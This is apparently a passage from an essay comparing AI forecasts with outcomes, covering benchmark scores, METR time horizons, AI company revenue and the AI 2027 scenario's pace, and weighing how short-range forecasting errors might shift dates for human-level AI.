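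Panel forecasts are easier to score because they name a figure and a date. Todd, who joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025, published a comparison in October 2026 that includes his own answers:

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
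| METR's 80% time horizon | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help | most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most forecasters about FrontierMath, and his forecast for the programming test was well above those of the average expert and superforecaster, so their forecasts missed by more than his. He also had not expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030. Part of the rise in FrontierMath scores may come from Epoch AI's correction of faulty problems.

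The largest surprise was in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved a Millennium Prize problem, 28 years before the date forecast in the latest survey. Mathematicians are still checking the proof, which could take years. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by December 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted it, though so many people make bold predictions that at least one was likely to be right.

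Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also extended low scores in a straight line. A score that starts at 2% and reaches 4% after one year would reach 12% after five years on a straight line, but about 40% if the odds of a correct answer doubled every year, as they would on the kind of S-shaped curve that Epoch AI's index uses.

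Todd's median forecast for the revenue of leading AI companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which now looks too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now. He thinks company leaders were a little too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months took six to 18 months.

*AI 2027* is the best-known scenario from the optimistic side. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and found that events in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. A later grading put the figure at 70% to 90%. The scenario has AI matching the best human coders in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that would take 35 months, until March 2028. At 70% to 90%, it would happen between mid-2027 and early 2028.

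This calculation assumes that the later events in the scenario will be delayed in the same proportion as the early ones. But the later events depend on AI increasingly speeding up AI research, which the events of 2025 hardly tested. The scenario also described the outcome its authors considered most likely, and their median dates were later, so their probability distribution could still be accurate if events run behind the scenario.

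### From short-range scores to long-range dates

Early forecasts were wrong about when human-level AI would arrive, while recent ones were wrong about test scores and revenue. These errors don't simply offset each other, because they concern different things. People could easily underestimate both how fast AI will learn to solve mathematics problems and how much else it must learn before it can do every job.

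The recent misses also provide less evidence than the same number of independent misses would. FrontierMath, the programming test and METR's time horizon all measure tasks with checkable answers, so a single cause, such as better training on those tasks, could have raised all three. Forecasters were much closer on measures of how AI affects ordinary work. The forecasts also all cover the same eighteen months, when progress continued at its faster pace. If progress had fallen back to the older trend, the same forecasters might have looked too optimistic.

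One could try to correct the long-range dates by the size of the short-range errors. Forecasters in August 2025 who expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours in 16 months saw it happen in about eight, half the time. Halving the survey's 18-year wait for HLMI moves the date from 2042 to about 2034. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was four or five times too slow, and the same correction would put HLMI around 2029. The forecasts about employment and GDP require no correction, which would leave the date at 2042. The result depends on which short-range question most resembles the long-range one, which nobody knows.

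Accuracy on short-range questions might instead identify the people whose long-range dates deserve more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute tested a similar idea using a tournament it ran in 2022. On one short-range question, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July 2025. Across all the short-range questions, the institute found no clear relation between participants' accuracy and their long-range estimates of the risk of human extinction. Estimates of risk aren't dates, but if the best short-range forecasters disagree about the risk, they may also disagree about the date.

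The recent record is still a reason to move forecast dates earlier, because rapid progress in mathematics and programming is more likely if human-level AI is near than if it is a century away. The size of the adjustment depends on when the forecast was made. The researchers who answered in December 2024 had seen none of these surprises, so their date of 2042 probably needs the largest adjustment. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave its dates in April and May 2026, after FrontierMath scores had passed 40%, and many of its members had presumably taken those scores into account. Moving the panel's date of 2050 earlier because of the same scores would count them twice.
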